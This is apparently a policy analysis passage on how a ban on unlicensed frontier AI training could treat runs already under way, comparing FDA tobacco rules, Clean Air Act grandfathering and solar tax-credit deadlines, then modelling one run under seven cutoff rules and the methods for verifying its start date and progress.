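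On 8 May 2026 the FDA replaced its old enforcement priorities with new guidance. The guidance repeats that unauthorised products are illegal, but says the agency will generally not prioritise action against an e-cigarette or nicotine pouch whose pending application it has accepted and filed. National Law Review's *FDA’s New ENDS and Nicotine Pouch Enforcement Guidance* (2026) stresses that this gives companies no legal protection. Associated Press' *FDA staff blindsided by move allowing more e-cigarettes and nicotine pouches* (2026) reported that, in practice, companies can now launch some products before the FDA has fully assessed them. Some enforcement officials learned of the policy the night before it was published.

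The earlier relief covered only products on sale by a fixed date. The new policy also helps products that nobody was selling then, so transitional relief has become a way to enter the market. ACS CAN expects thousands of unauthorised products to arrive or remain on sale, and a lawsuit begun in July seeks to overturn the guidance. The maker of the Naked 100 brand wants to defend the guidance in court, arguing that a reversal could push its products off the shelves (Law360's *Vape Co. Eyes Intervention In FDA E-Cigarette Suit*). Companies that have built a business on temporary permission have a strong reason to fight its removal.

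Refusals have not settled matters either. In August a federal appeals court overturned denials covering more than 1.2 million flavoured products because the FDA had unlawfully imposed a standard that amounted to a "de facto ban", according to Anderson's *US court overturns FDA vape denials over unlawful rule* (2026). Law360's *5th Circ. Tells FDA To 'Rethink' Rule Behind E-Cig Rejection* reports that the court held the repeated denials were in effect a rule, which the agency must rethink or adopt properly. An AI authority that refused to license a group of runs on the basis of a test it had never published could lose in the same way, and the runs might finish before it had corrected the test.

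In September the FDA (2026) announced that it would consider replacing its application rules, citing a widespread illicit market and the pace of new products.

### Why a pending application is worth having

When a product can stay on sale during review, an application with no chance of approval becomes more profitable the longer the FDA takes to refuse it. Suppose an e-cigarette earns its maker $40,000 a month and an application costs $200,000. If the FDA refuses the product after six months, in line with the statutory limit, the company has earned $240,000, which barely covers the cost of applying. If the refusal takes five years, the company has earned $2.4 million.

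Better evidence raises the chance of authorisation, but it doesn't help a company sell its product during the review. An application with little evidence may even stay pending longer, because the FDA writes to ask for what is missing and gives the company weeks to reply. Each application also adds to the queue, which lengthens the wait for the others and makes all of them more valuable.

The tobacco record is consistent with this account but does not prove that companies filed weak applications on purpose. FDA officials told GAO that thin reports were the main cause of delay, while manufacturers blamed late and inadequate guidance. Both explanations are plausible, and some guidance did come late. The FDA did not tell companies that they needed an environmental assessment until most had already filed.

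Delays hurt companies that wait for permission. In Law360's *RJ Reynolds Wants In On Suit Over FDA Vape Review Rule*, subsidiaries of Altria and R.J. Reynolds complain that slow reviews hold back their products for years while illegal Chinese ones flood the market. They have an interest in saying so, but Reason's *The FDA promises to streamline the dauntingly complex rules* (2026) also describes a huge backlog and reports that the FDA routinely exceeds its 180-day limit for reviews.

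If a developer with 100 days of training left could continue while its application was pending, even a regulator that met a 180-day review deadline would decide after the model was finished. Refusing a tobacco application late still does some good, because sales stop and fewer people take up the product, but an AI developer refused late would still have the model.

The FDA's experience suggests two partial remedies. One is to protect only applications that pass an initial check, as the 2026 guidance does. This excludes empty filings, but not bad applications that are complete. The other is a time limit, like Grimm's one-year limit. That limit had little effect because sales could continue afterwards unless the FDA acted, and the FDA had far too many products to pursue. An AI authority could use licensed chips to make permission lapse automatically, but the limit would still have to be shorter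 than the time left in the run.

### The case for letting sales continue

The FDA's main argument in 2019 was that taking e-cigarettes off the market abruptly could do harm. Mitch Zeller, then head of its tobacco centre, warned the court of a "genuine risk" that former smokers who had switched to e-cigarettes would go back to cigarettes. Grimm took this seriously enough to reject the four-month deadline. The evidence was weaker than the industry claimed, since the FDA itself told the court that there was not enough data to conclude whether e-cigarettes help people quit. Even without that proof, there is reason to be cautious about withdrawing them, because many users are addicted and the cigarettes still on sale are probably worse.

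It also seems unfair for a company that applied on time with good evidence to lose its business because the FDA had not hired enough scientists to review the application in time. The FDA added that a very short deadline would bring in rushed applications, which take longer to review.

Applications also give the regulator information. A full application must describe the ingredients, the manufacturing methods and all known research on health risks, and the FDA can demand samples. Companies that expect to lose their product whether or not they apply have little reason to provide this information. The FDA relied on the 2011 reports to pick out the roughly 1,000 products that most needed scientific review.

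These arguments support leaving a released AI model in service while an authority reviews it, because customers depend on it and might turn to something less safe. They are much weaker for an unfinished run, which has no customers. The authority could also get the information without letting the run continue, by allowing only developers that file by the deadline to keep their checkpoints and be considered for a licence, with training stopped until it decides. Slow review would then cost developers money, giving them good reason to send a complete application the first time. The authority would have less reason to hurry, so a binding time limit on its decisions would matter more than it did for tobacco.

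## Power plants and solar farms judged by when construction began

Power plants take years to build, so legislators who change the rules have to decide how to treat half-built ones. American land and energy law often lets a project stay under the old rules if construction had begun by the cutoff date. Courts and agencies then have to decide what counts as beginning construction.

### Permits, foundations and money spent

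American courts developed the vested-rights doctrine for landowners who are partway through a building when the zoning rules change. In most states, an owner may finish under the old rules if they have done substantial work or taken on substantial costs in good-faith reliance on a valid permit. In 1976 the California Supreme Court refused to exempt a developer called Avco from a new coastal permit requirement because it had no building permits, although it had already spent more than $2 million preparing its land.

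Some courts judge whether work is "substantial" by the amount of work or money alone, while others compare it with the cost of the whole project. Under the second approach, $2 million is 20 per cent of a $10 million project but 1 per cent of a $200 million one. Washington State avoids the question by fixing owners' rights when they file a complete permit application, although owners can rush an application much more easily than a building.

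The good-faith requirement discourages rushing, because a court may refuse to protect an owner who started work only to beat a rule they knew was coming. The requirement would be hard to apply to AI because frontier developers have known about the Sanders-Casar bill since September 2026. A strict test could exclude every run started since then, and a lenient one might exclude none. Developers have also never needed a permit to train, so they have none to rely on, though a court might protect work that was lawful without one.

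Tax officials have written more detailed tests, because American tax credits for wind and solar power have often depended on when construction began. *Beginning of Construction Requirements* (2025), a notice from the IRS, the federal tax agency, requires "physical work of a significant nature". Digging the foundation for a wind turbine qualifies, but clearing the site, drilling test holes, obtaining permits and arranging finance do not. Factory work on a part also qualifies if the manufacturer does it under a binding contract signed beforehand and does not normally keep that part in stock. The notice sets no minimum amount of work.

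The older alternative, the Five Percent Safe Harbor, lets a developer qualify by spending 5 per cent of the project's cost. Under either test, the developer must also keep building. The IRS assumes the developer has done so if the project enters service within four calendar years after the year construction began.

| Test | Energy project | Nearest equivalent in AI training |
|---|---|---|
| Physical work | Digging a turbine foundation | Training the parameters of the final model |
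| Binding contract | Ordering a custom transformer | Booking chips with no right to cancel |
| Share of cost | Spending 5 per cent of the total | Using 5 per cent of the planned compute |
| Continuous progress | Entering service within four calendar years | Saving dated checkpoints and finishing by a fixed date |

AI developers could meet the cost test far too easily. By Scher and colleagues' figures, a cluster of 100,000 H100 chips could finish a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about twelve days, so it would complete 5 per cent of the run in about fourteen hours. A physical-work test with no minimum would be even easier to meet, because the first minute of training would satisfy it. Excluding preliminary work would help less than it does in construction, since a small test run and the first hour of a large run can look the same.

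The IRS also treats several facilities as one project if they share enough features, such as an owner, a site, a substation or a loan. Work on one turbine can therefore protect a whole wind farm. If an AI authority copied this rule, a developer could start training one model and claim protection for a family of related ones. The continuity test would be more useful, because it would end protection for a run started only to secure that protection.

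### Old power plants under the Clean Air Act

Under the Clean Air Act of 1970, a plant counts as new if its construction began after the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed the emission standard that applies to it. A company therefore cannot avoid a standard by starting construction while the EPA finishes writing it.

Under a later part of the Act, an owner has "commenced" construction once it has the necessary air-quality permits and has either begun continuous construction on the site or signed building contracts that it could not cancel without substantial loss. A company can therefore meet the definition before it breaks ground. An equivalent rule for AI would protect a developer that had made a large, non-refundable booking of chips, even if it had not begun training.

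The Act's New Source Review programme requires a permit before a company builds a large new source of pollution or substantially alters an old one. It imposed costly controls on sulphur dioxide from new coal boilers but not existing ones (Bialek, Gregory and colleagues, 2022, *Still your grandfather's boiler*). This exemption had no end date, but an old plant could lose it by making a "major modification".

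The National Research Council's *Interim Report of the Committee on Changes in New Source Review Programs* (2005) defines a modification as any physical or operational change that significantly increases a plant's emissions. The Clean Air Act does not exempt even very small increases. But the EPA, with the courts' approval, exempted increases it considered insignificant, according to the National Research Council's *New Source Review for Stationary Sources of Air Pollution* (2006). It also exempted "routine maintenance, repair, and replacement", and people have argued ever since about what is routine.

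That exception became more valuable as engineering improved. By the early 1980s, according to the Congressional Research Service (2003), companies could refurbish an old plant to keep it running efficiently. This "life extension" cost less than building a new plant with modern pollution controls, as long as the work did not count as a modification.

Many old plants stayed exempt for decades. In the 2000s, Potts reported in the Harvard Environmental Law Review that only about a quarter of power plants had fully updated pollution controls and that more than 60 per cent were wholly exempt from many of the Act's requirements. In 1998 Senator Patrick Leahy proposed giving existing plants ten years to meet New Source Review standards, and Senator Joseph Lieberman introduced a similar bill. Congress passed neither, according to *Billboards and Big Utilities*, a note in the Yale Law Journal.

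### Whether the exemption kept plants open longer

Stavins (2005), in *Vintage-Differentiated Environmental Regulation*, explains why legislators like rules that are stricter for newer plants. Pollution controls often cost less to build into a new plant than to add to an old one, owners consider it unfair to change the rules midway, and existing companies can lobby while future ones can't. But such rules slow the replacement of old equipment and can leave pollution higher than it would have been without regulation.

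Suppose an old plant makes electricity for $30 a megawatt-hour and emits 10 units of pollution. A new plant without controls would cost $28 and emit 7 units. Controls would add $6 and cut its emissions to 2. With no regulation, the owner builds the new plant and emissions fall to 7. If the law requires controls only on new plants, the new plant costs $34, so the owner keeps the old one and emissions stay at 10. If old plants also had to install controls, adding $8, the old plant would cost $38, so the owner would build the new one and emissions would fall to 2.

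Some legal scholars think something like this happened. *Struggling for Context* (Oren 2016) reports that Richard Revesz and Jack Lienke, in *Struggling for Air*, call the exemption the Act's tragic flaw because it encouraged old plants to keep running. Bruce Huber describes the exemption as the most notorious case of over-generous transition relief.

The measured effects are less dramatic. *The Economic Effects of Vintage Differentiated Regulations* (Bushnell and Wolfram, 2006), a draft, found lower capital spending, no clear effect on efficiency, and suggestive evidence that coal plants stayed open longer. The published version, *Enforcement of vintage differentiated regulations* (Bushnell and Wolfram, 2012), concentrates on a period when the government enforced the modification rule more strictly. If owners feared that an upgrade would end their exemption, they should have invested less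 during that period. The paper found that they did invest less, but it found no discernible effect on operating costs, fuel efficiency or emissions.

The 2012 study measures how owners responded to the risk of losing the exemption, not how many years the exemption added to a plant's life. The added years are harder to isolate, because owners also keep old coal plants when coal is cheap or when demand grows too slowly to justify a new plant. The evidence that the modification rule discouraged investment is therefore fairly good, but the evidence that the exemption prolonged the plants' lives is weaker.

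The government could not solve both problems by changing what counted as a modification. Nash and Revesz (2007), in *Grandfathering and Environmental Regulation*, examined a Bush administration policy that made it easier to upgrade old plants. They accepted that the policy would allow some useful modernisation but argued that it would discourage other modernisation, because an owner who can cheaply renew an exempt plant has less reason to replace it. They concluded that exemptions without significant limits create bad incentives and that fairness does not justify them.

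### China's rush to finish solar farms

The Clean Air Act's effects took decades to appear, but China's solar deadline produced a measurable rush within months. In February 2025 the government announced that it would end guaranteed electricity prices for new wind and solar projects. Projects operating before 1 June kept prices tied to the local price of coal power, according to Carbon Brief's *China Briefing 12 June 2025* (2025), so builders had about four months to finish.

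The monthly figures in the table come from Patel (2026), in *Chart*, and from Bernreuter Research's *Solar demand in China slightly recovers after slump in spring* (2026). The totals for longer periods combine Patel's numbers with half-year figures in TaiyangNews' *China’s June 2025 Solar PV Additions Fall To 14.36 GW* (2025). One gigawatt (GW) is a billion watts.

| Period | New solar capacity in China |
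|---|---|
| January–March 2025 | About 60 GW |
| April 2025 | 45 GW |
| May 2025 | 93 GW |
| June 2025 | 14 GW |
| July–December 2025 | About 103 GW |
| April 2026 | 10 GW |
| June 2026 | 12 GW |

Builders installed almost 30 per cent of the year's new capacity in May alone, and June's figure was 85 per cent lower than May's. Besides the price deadline, another cause was a rule that took effect on 1 May and made it harder to connect rooftop panels to the grid, as reported in Energy Connects' *China’s June Solar Installations Plummet as New Rules Take Hold*. That rule probably explains some of April's installations.

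Most of the rush seems to have been projects built earlier than planned. China added 277 GW of solar capacity in 2024 and 315 GW in 2025, and Bernreuter Research expects about 220 GW in 2026. That would make about 535 GW for 2025 and 2026 combined, slightly less than the 554 GW that two years at the 2024 rate would have added.

This comparison cannot show that every project would have gone ahead anyway, because the new prices also discouraged building after the cutoff. If builders had only brought projects forward, installations should have dropped and then recovered. By March 2026 they had nearly recovered, to 1.2 per cent below March 2024, but in May they were 54 per cent below May 2024. The new pricing system is a more likely cause of a slump that late. David Fishman, an energy consultant quoted by Patel, says developers and banks are still working out how to finance projects without guaranteed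 revenue. Some of the solar farms finished in May 2025 might therefore never have been built if they could not have met the deadline.

Installations picked up later in 2026. China had 1,330 GW of solar capacity at the end of October, 16.3 per cent more than a year earlier, according to Xinhua's *截至10月底全国累计发电装机容量达41.6亿千瓦* (2026). That implies China added about 186 GW in twelve months, still a third less than in 2024.

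### The American rush to start them

A US law signed on 4 July 2025 cut short tax credits that cover 30 per cent or more of a solar project's cost. Projects could keep the credits if construction began by 4 July 2026 and finished within a four-year window. Projects started later would have to enter service by the end of 2027 to qualify.

Three days after signing the law, President Trump ordered the Treasury to prevent the "artificial acceleration or manipulation of eligibility". In August the IRS, which is part of the Treasury, withdrew the five per cent test for wind projects and all but the smallest solar ones, leaving only the physical-work test. The IRS said it wanted a substantial portion of each project built by the deadline. But the physical-work test set no minimum amount of work, so a developer could pass by doing work that cost less than the old test had required it to spend.

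A federal court struck down the notice on 6 June 2026, four weeks before the deadline. The IRS had not explained how developers that used the five per cent test were evading the law, or why it had rejected narrower remedies, according to Gibson Dunn's *Federal Court Vacates IRS Guidance Limiting Grandfathering Safe Harbor* (2026). The firm advised developers to document both tests, because an appeal could outlast the deadline. A licensing authority that tightened its definition of a started run during a transition could face similar litigation, and AI developers would not know which runs were protected.

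The consultancy Wood Mackenzie estimated that developers had secured the credits for 216 to 240 GW of solar projects by the deadline. St. John (2026) reports in *Solar and wind try to navigate Trump’s obstacle course for tax credits* that 61 per cent of this capacity had qualified before the law passed. About 85 per cent of the projects had qualified before December 2025. Developers rushed to qualify early because they expected the credits to end and then feared that the administration would add more restrictions. A cutoff on the day of the announcement would therefore have come too late to prevent most of the rush.

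To meet the physical-work test, developers signed contracts for custom equipment, especially the large transformers that connect a solar farm to the grid. Bigger companies can later move a transformer from a delayed project to one on schedule, but small firms have fewer projects to choose from. Some gave up projects they could have finished by 2030, because they could not afford the risk of starting early. A start test for AI could have the same effect. A company with many chips could begin several runs and decide later which to complete, while a smaller developer might be able to start only one.

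The rush also led investors and buyers to question whether some of the hurried work really qualifies, according to Law360's *Clean-Energy Projects Face Scrutiny After Tax Credit Rush*. Solar installations fell 14 per cent to 43.2 GW in 2025. The *Solar Market Insight Report 2025 Year in Review*, from the American solar trade association SEIA, attributes part of the fall to developers having less need to connect projects by the end of the year and more need to begin new ones. In the second quarter of 2026, installations were 45 per cent higher than a year earlier as developers worked through their protected projects, according to SEIA's *Solar Market Insight Report Q3 2026*.

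There is little sign yet that the deadline will increase the total amount of solar built. SEIA expects about 44 GW of new solar a year through 2031, so the protected projects amount to roughly five years of ordinary building. Developers seem mostly to have secured credits for projects they already intended to build. PV Tech's *The race is on for US solar developers to reach safe harbour* reports a more optimistic view, that the deadline could raise the total over four years because projects that missed it will hurry to finish by the end of 2027.

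### What a training deadline would bring forward

A solar farm finished in May instead of July produces about the same electricity over its lifetime, so moving a project forward does little lasting harm. The important question is how many extra projects the deadline creates. Under a training ban, moving a run forward does as much harm as creating an extra one, because a developer that planned to train a model in July but finishes it in May, before a June cutoff, has a model that the ban would otherwise have prevented.

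If the rule protected only finished models, developers would have less room to rush than Chinese solar builders had, because nobody can make many more advanced chips in four months. Suppose a company has three runs planned for the coming year, each needing its whole cluster for four months. With four months' notice, it could finish only one unless it outbid other users to rent more chips. The rush would mainly shift chips from small experiments and customers to the largest runs, much as American testers replaced small nuclear tests with large ones before March 1976.

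If the rule protected any run that had started, the supply of chips would hardly limit the number of protected runs. A company could start three runs in an afternoon and finish them over the following year. Most of these would be runs it had already planned, which the ban would otherwise have stopped. The company might also start runs it had no firm plan to finish, to keep an option it could not get later. Solar developers had less reason to do this, because they could still build after the deadline without the tax credits.

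Requiring runs to have completed a minimum share of their compute would limit starts made in name only, but the share would have to be far above 5 per cent, and a threshold that high works much like a completion test. An early cutoff, such as the proposal date used in the Clean Air Act, avoids that problem but cannot prevent a rush to start runs before the proposal.

### How long exempt models would stay in use

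AI developers usually replace a model when they have trained a better one. A ban would stop them from training a better one without a licence, so an exempt model could be the best its developer was ever allowed to own. Like the owner of an old coal plant, the developer would have good reason to keep it running, and would spend less on maintenance because a model's parameters do not wear out.

An old power plant that stays open longer takes the place of a cleaner new one, whereas the ban would forbid new models because they might be more dangerous than the old ones. Keeping an old model in service would therefore do harm mainly if a licensed model could do the same work more safely. Customers might still stay with the old model if it were cheaper, and its developer, having already paid for the training, could afford to charge less for it.

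Bushnell and Wolfram's finding makes it more plausible that developers would leave security flaws unfixed if any update ended the exemption. The EPA's exception for routine work would be a poor solution because developers could describe a large upgrade as maintenance, whereas a numerical cap would leave less room for dispute.

The failed bills of 1998 suggest that it is easier for legislators to include an expiry date at the start than to add one later. *Billboards and Big Utilities* applies ideas from land-use law to old power plants, and that law offers a way to choose the date. Zoning authorities sometimes let an owner keep a forbidden use, such as a billboard, only long enough to recover a reasonable part of the investment. If a model cost $600 million to train and earned $50 million a month after running costs, its developer would recover the training cost in a year. That would support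 a sunset period of about a year, far shorter than the ten years Leahy proposed for coal plants.

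## One training run under seven cutoff rules

The effect of a cutoff rule is easiest to see on a single run. A developer starts training a model of 10²⁶ FLOP one morning, and that afternoon the government announces a ban on unlicensed frontier training, effective in 90 days. The developer uses 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips or their equivalent. Each chip can perform up to 989 trillion operations a second (989 teraFLOP), and the run uses 40 per cent of that capacity, a share that engineers call utilisation. The cluster therefore performs

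20,000 × 989 × 10¹² × 0.4 ≈ 7.9 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second

or about 6.8 × 10²³ a day, so the run takes 146 days. When the ban takes effect, it is 62 per cent complete and needs another 56 days.

If the developer doubled its chips on the first day and lost no utilisation, it would finish in 73 days, 17 days before the ban. In practice, chips in a larger cluster spend more time waiting for one another, which lowers utilisation. With 40,000 chips, the run would finish before the ban at any utilisation above about 33 per cent, but at 30 per cent it would finish about a week after the ban began.

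### How realistic the example is

The size fits the evidence from 2026. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released that year took less than 10²⁶ FLOP, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), which draws on *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), by Anthropic's chief science officer. The opening post of *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong, cites a clarification that the figure includes post-training. The largest known run, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, according to the research institute Epoch AI. A participant in the LessWrong discussion guesses that the run Anthropic has postponed to January will take 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

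The length is plausible too. Epoch AI finds that frontier runs have become about 1.4 times longer each year since 2020. It calculates that runs longer than about nine months are not worthwhile, because the developer would do better to wait for improved chips and algorithms.

The 20,000-chip cluster is too small to represent a leading company. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that each of five leading developers used the equivalent of between 0.6 and 1.7 million H100s in December 2025, so the cluster is 1 to 3 per cent of one company's supply. Most of those chips were not used for final training runs. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) puts final runs at 10 per cent of OpenAI's research computing budget in 2024, and at 12 and 23 per cent for two Chinese companies. A developer in a hurry could therefore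 move chips from its experiments to a final run. With a tenth of OpenAI's December 2025 supply and 40 per cent utilisation, it could complete a run as large as Grok 4's within the 90 days.

A ban with 90 days' notice would therefore interrupt runs by smaller developers, or larger runs. The percentages in the example also hold for a run of 10²⁷ FLOP on 200,000 chips.

However, they are sensitive to engineering choices. Denain and Wu assume 15 to 35 per cent utilisation for pre-training, but their assumption is for H800 chips, which have slower connections than H100s. Some developers also train with 8-bit rather than 16-bit numbers, which by Denain and Wu's figures lets a chip perform about 50 per cent more operations. Scher and colleagues assume an even higher speed.

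| Assumption about the 20,000 chips | Length of the run | Complete on day 90 |
|---|---|---|
| 15 per cent utilisation | 390 days | 23 per cent |
| 35 per cent utilisation | 167 days | 54 per cent |
| 40 per cent utilisation, as in the example | 146 days | 62 per cent |
| 40 per cent utilisation with 8-bit numbers | 96 days | 94 per cent |
| Speed assumed by Scher and colleagues | 58 days | Already finished |

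### What happens to the run

In this comparison, the ban forbids both further training and any use of the model unless the rule exempts it.

| What the rule protects | The run at its planned pace | What the developer gains by hurrying after the announcement |
|---|---|---|
| Runs begun before the announcement | Finishes on day 146 | Nothing |
| Runs begun before entry into force | Finishes on day 146 | Nothing for this run, but time to begin others |
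| Models whose training is complete | Stops at 62 per cent | The whole model |
| Models already released | Stops at 62 per cent | The whole model, if it also has time to release it |
| Existing models, with 10²³ FLOP of further training | Stops 3.5 hours after the ban begins | A better checkpoint, or the whole model if it finishes |
| Runs that the authority approves individually | Finishes under inspection, moves to the joint project or ends | Depends on the criteria and on what happens during the review |
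| Nothing | Stops at 62 per cent | At most a few weeks' use of the finished model |

A cutoff at the announcement protects this run by a few hours. If the cutoff were midnight the night before, the run would have to stop, so a model worth hundreds of millions of dollars could depend on one timestamp. Once the run qualifies, the developer has a reason to keep it going for as long as possible and no reason to speed up.

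A cutoff at entry into force protects the run equally well, but gives the developer 90 days to begin others. Requiring a minimum share of each run's compute to be complete by then would limit how many qualify. On this cluster, the developer could bring twelve runs of 10²⁶ FLOP to 5 per cent by the deadline, two to 25 per cent, or one to 50 per cent. Finishing all twelve on the same chips would take more than four years, so an end date for exempt runs would help as much as the minimum share.

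If only completed models are exempt, the developer needs about 32,500 chips from the first day to finish in time, or about 39,000 if it waits a month before adding them. It could instead shorten the run. Training programs usually make smaller adjustments to the model towards the end, which noticeably improves it. By bringing that stage forward to the last weeks before the ban, the developer could have a finished model of about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP without renting extra chips. Epoch AI estimates that better algorithms divide the compute needed for a given result by about three each year. At that rate, the shortened run would produce a model only about five months behind the planned one.

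Under a release test, the developer has to finish safety testing as well as training by day 90. If it normally tests a model for 30 days before release, it has to finish training by day 60, which takes about 49,000 chips. With 40,000 it finishes on day 73 and has 17 days left, so it must drop almost half the tests or lose the model. A completion test avoids this, because testing can continue after the deadline. A government that wanted to exempt only publicly available models could still record a model on the day its training ended and allow release later, once the tests were done. Under a release test, the developer could also release a half-trained checkpoint on day 89, but that would save the rest of the run only under something like the European Commission's "entire lifecycle" reading.

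The MIRI draft treaty's allowance of 10²³ FLOP takes the run from 61.5 to 61.6 per cent, and the developer may go on using the result. Under this rule, the benefit of hurrying grows gradually with the compute added before the ban. Ten thousand extra chips for the last 30 days would add about 10 percentage points, whereas under a completion test they would bring no benefit unless the run finished. A larger allowance, proportional to the compute already used, would encourage more hurry. If it were a third, as in the European Commission's test for outside modifiers, the developer could train for another 30 days and reach 82 per cent, and each extra operation before the deadline would allow a third of an operation after it.

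The effect of case-by-case permission depends mostly on whether training may continue during the review. If it may, the run will finish before any review that takes longer than 56 days. If training has to stop, a 90-day review that ends in approval delays completion until day 236. The developer gains nothing by hurrying if the authority judges only what the model can do, not how complete the run is. For an approved run, inspectors could test a checkpoint after every 5 per cent of the compute, or about once a week in this case, and stop training if a prohibited ability appeared.

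With no exemption, a developer's sensible response is to stop training on the day of the announcement. At the $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour that Denain and Wu assume, the 90 days of training would cost between $65 million and $130 million and leave a checkpoint the developer could not use. The developer might continue anyway if it expected the ban to be postponed. EU legislators postponed the AI Act's high-risk requirements only six days before they were due to apply.

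### Ways around the rules

A placeholder run exists only to claim a start date. On 1,000 chips for one day, it would use about 0.03 per cent of the planned 10²⁶ FLOP. The authority could ask for evidence that the developer had been ready to train in earnest, such as finished training data, results from smaller test runs and chip reservations for the full period. It could also require steady progress, for example at least half the compute planned for each week. Keeping three placeholders going, each with a planned size of 10²⁶ FLOP, would then occupy 30,000 chips, which a company with a million chips could easily spare but a small developer could not.

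If the exemption covers whatever the developer had planned, developers have a reason to overstate their plans. The authority can check a plan against Epoch AI's nine-month limit. In that time 20,000 chips can perform about 1.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so a registered plan for 10²⁷ FLOP on this cluster, which would take four years, isn't credible. The developer might answer that it had intended to add chips later, which Epoch AI considers technically possible, so the authority should count only chips already under contract at the cutoff. A minimum-progress test gives developers a reason to understate their plans instead. A run that has used 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP is 5 per cent complete if the plan was 10²⁶, but 25 per cent complete if the plan was 2 × 10²⁵. If the authority used one registered total both to measure progress and to cap the run, overstating the plan would make the progress test harder to pass, and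 understating it would lower the cap.

The cap also prevents a developer from continuing an old run forever. A commenter on backslashN's post infers from published training data that OpenAI and Anthropic probably already continue pre-training their existing models. An exempt run therefore needs a compute limit and an end date. In the example, these could be 10²⁶ FLOP and day 160, which leaves two weeks for breakdowns.

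A cap on compute does not stop the developer from changing its methods partway through the run. If a new technique tripled the value of each operation, the remaining 38 per cent of the compute would be worth more than all the compute in the original plan. The authority could require the developer to keep to the code and data it had registered, except to repair faults. It would then have to decide what counts as a repair, much as the EPA has had to decide what counts as routine maintenance at a power plant.

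The developer could also use the exempt model to build a new one, either by copying its parameters and training the copy further or by generating training data for a smaller model. The authority could count all the compute in a model's ancestry, including that of any model the developer deliberately used to generate training data. A new model of 9 × 10²³ FLOP, which inspectors could approve under the MIRI draft, would then count as more than 10²⁶ if it had been trained on the output of the example's model. The rule would need to be limited to deliberate use because text from the web already contains the output of many AI models, and tracing all of it would bring almost every new model under the rule.

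### Dating the run and measuring its progress

Evidence of a start date is most convincing if it existed before anyone needed it. A register in which developers declare large runs in advance, like the European Commission's, would settle most disputes. Without one, an inspector could turn to invoices. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent it from cloud companies, which keep their own dated records of who used which chips. Some of these cloud companies also invest in the developers, so their records are not fully independent. Google DeepMind and Meta's AI laboratory use their parent companies' chips. Even a genuine invoice shows only that somebody was paying for the chips, which could have been serving customers rather than training a model.

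Logs of what the chips were doing would show more. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that AI companies record every job's chip-hours, time window and person responsible, plus the code and data for research jobs. For jobs that run a finished model, companies would also record whether the output feeds into training, which would help inspectors find distillation. Each company would publish a summary, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor would check it.

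By day 90, such a log would show 43.2 million of the example run's planned 70.2 million chip-hours. That correctly puts the run at 62 per cent complete if utilisation stays constant. Chip-hours alone don't give the number of operations, because 43.2 million chip-hours amount to 6.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP at 40 per cent utilisation but only 2.3 × 10²⁵ at 15 per cent. The difference is larger still in reinforcement learning, where the chips spend much of their time generating attempts at tasks. Denain and Wu assume 5 to 20 per cent utilisation there, so the 10²³ FLOP allowance would last between 7 and 28 hours instead of 3.5. An authority that sets limits in FLOP therefore needs performance readings from the chips as well as chip-hours.

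Dean and Larsen argue that their basic method would fail against companies determined to cheat, but that extra auditing measures could limit the error to about 6 per cent. For a company with a million chips, 6 per cent of all compute is 60,000 chips, three times as many as the cluster in the example. An audit with that error could confirm roughly how a company divides its compute and still miss an entire frontier run.

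Cryptographic commitments can make the records hard to backdate. On the first day, the developer would deposit with the authority a hash of its code, its list of training data and the starting parameters. It would then deposit a hash of each new checkpoint, perhaps daily. The hashes reveal nothing about the model, but any file that the developer later produces to match one must have existed at the time of the deposit. Developers cannot backdate a deposit, so the system protects honest developers only if it is running before the announcement.

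A matching file might still be a fake that the developer prepared in advance. To test this, an inspector could take a checkpoint, rerun the next hour of training with the registered code and data, and see whether the result matches the developer's next checkpoint. Rerunning ten randomly chosen hours would use about 0.3 per cent of the run's compute. The inspector would have a 65 per cent chance of finding at least one faked hour if the developer had faked a tenth of them, and a 97 per cent chance if it had faked three tenths. The developer would have to save checkpoints hourly or be able to recreate them. At a terabyte each, hourly copies of the full run would fill about 3.5 petabytes, and the extra data needed to resume training would add several times that. The match would be approximate, because large clusters add numbers in varying order and round them slightly differently each time.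 The inspector would have to allow some discrepancy, and a skilled cheat could try to keep its fakes within that margin.

Pre-training loss can be checked without relying on the developer's logs. It measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, and it falls as training proceeds. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed it as a common measure of progress across developers. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, objects that OpenAI's and Anthropic's figures per token (a word or fragment of a word) are not comparable, because Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens. This objection does not apply within a single run, where the text is divided in the same way throughout. An inspector could test the day-90 checkpoint on private text and compare the result with the forecast the developer made before the run. Kaplan notes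 that researchers already use loss to forecast how strong a model will be after pre-training.

Loss is an imprecise measure of progress, though, because it changes slowly late in a run. If it falls by 3.4 per cent with each doubling of compute, a 1 per cent measurement error would put the example run anywhere between 50 and 75 per cent complete. Past models are also a poor guide to how loss should fall. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that OpenAI's loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than between 2022 and 2025. Developers can also manipulate the measure. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) point out in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that someone could build an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z, which would predict ordinary text badly and so look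 less advanced than it was.

In late 2026 most of these methods were still proposals or voluntary practices. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports how the company divides its compute and announces a plan to give outside evaluators the same kind of access its internal risk teams have. An inspector with that access could examine logs and question staff, but only with the company's consent. Scher and colleagues wanted chips that could report their own use without risk of tampering, but such chips still needed development in 2025, so the plan relies at first on inspectors with continuous physical access to the chips. A government that announced a ban in early 2027 would probably have to use invoices, company logs and interviews to date the runs.

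### Custody, transfer and deletion

Four of the seven rules stop the example run at about 62 per cent, and case-by-case review can also stop it there. The developer then holds a checkpoint that took 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. The authority could leave it with the developer under seal, take it into custody, transfer it to the joint project or order its deletion.

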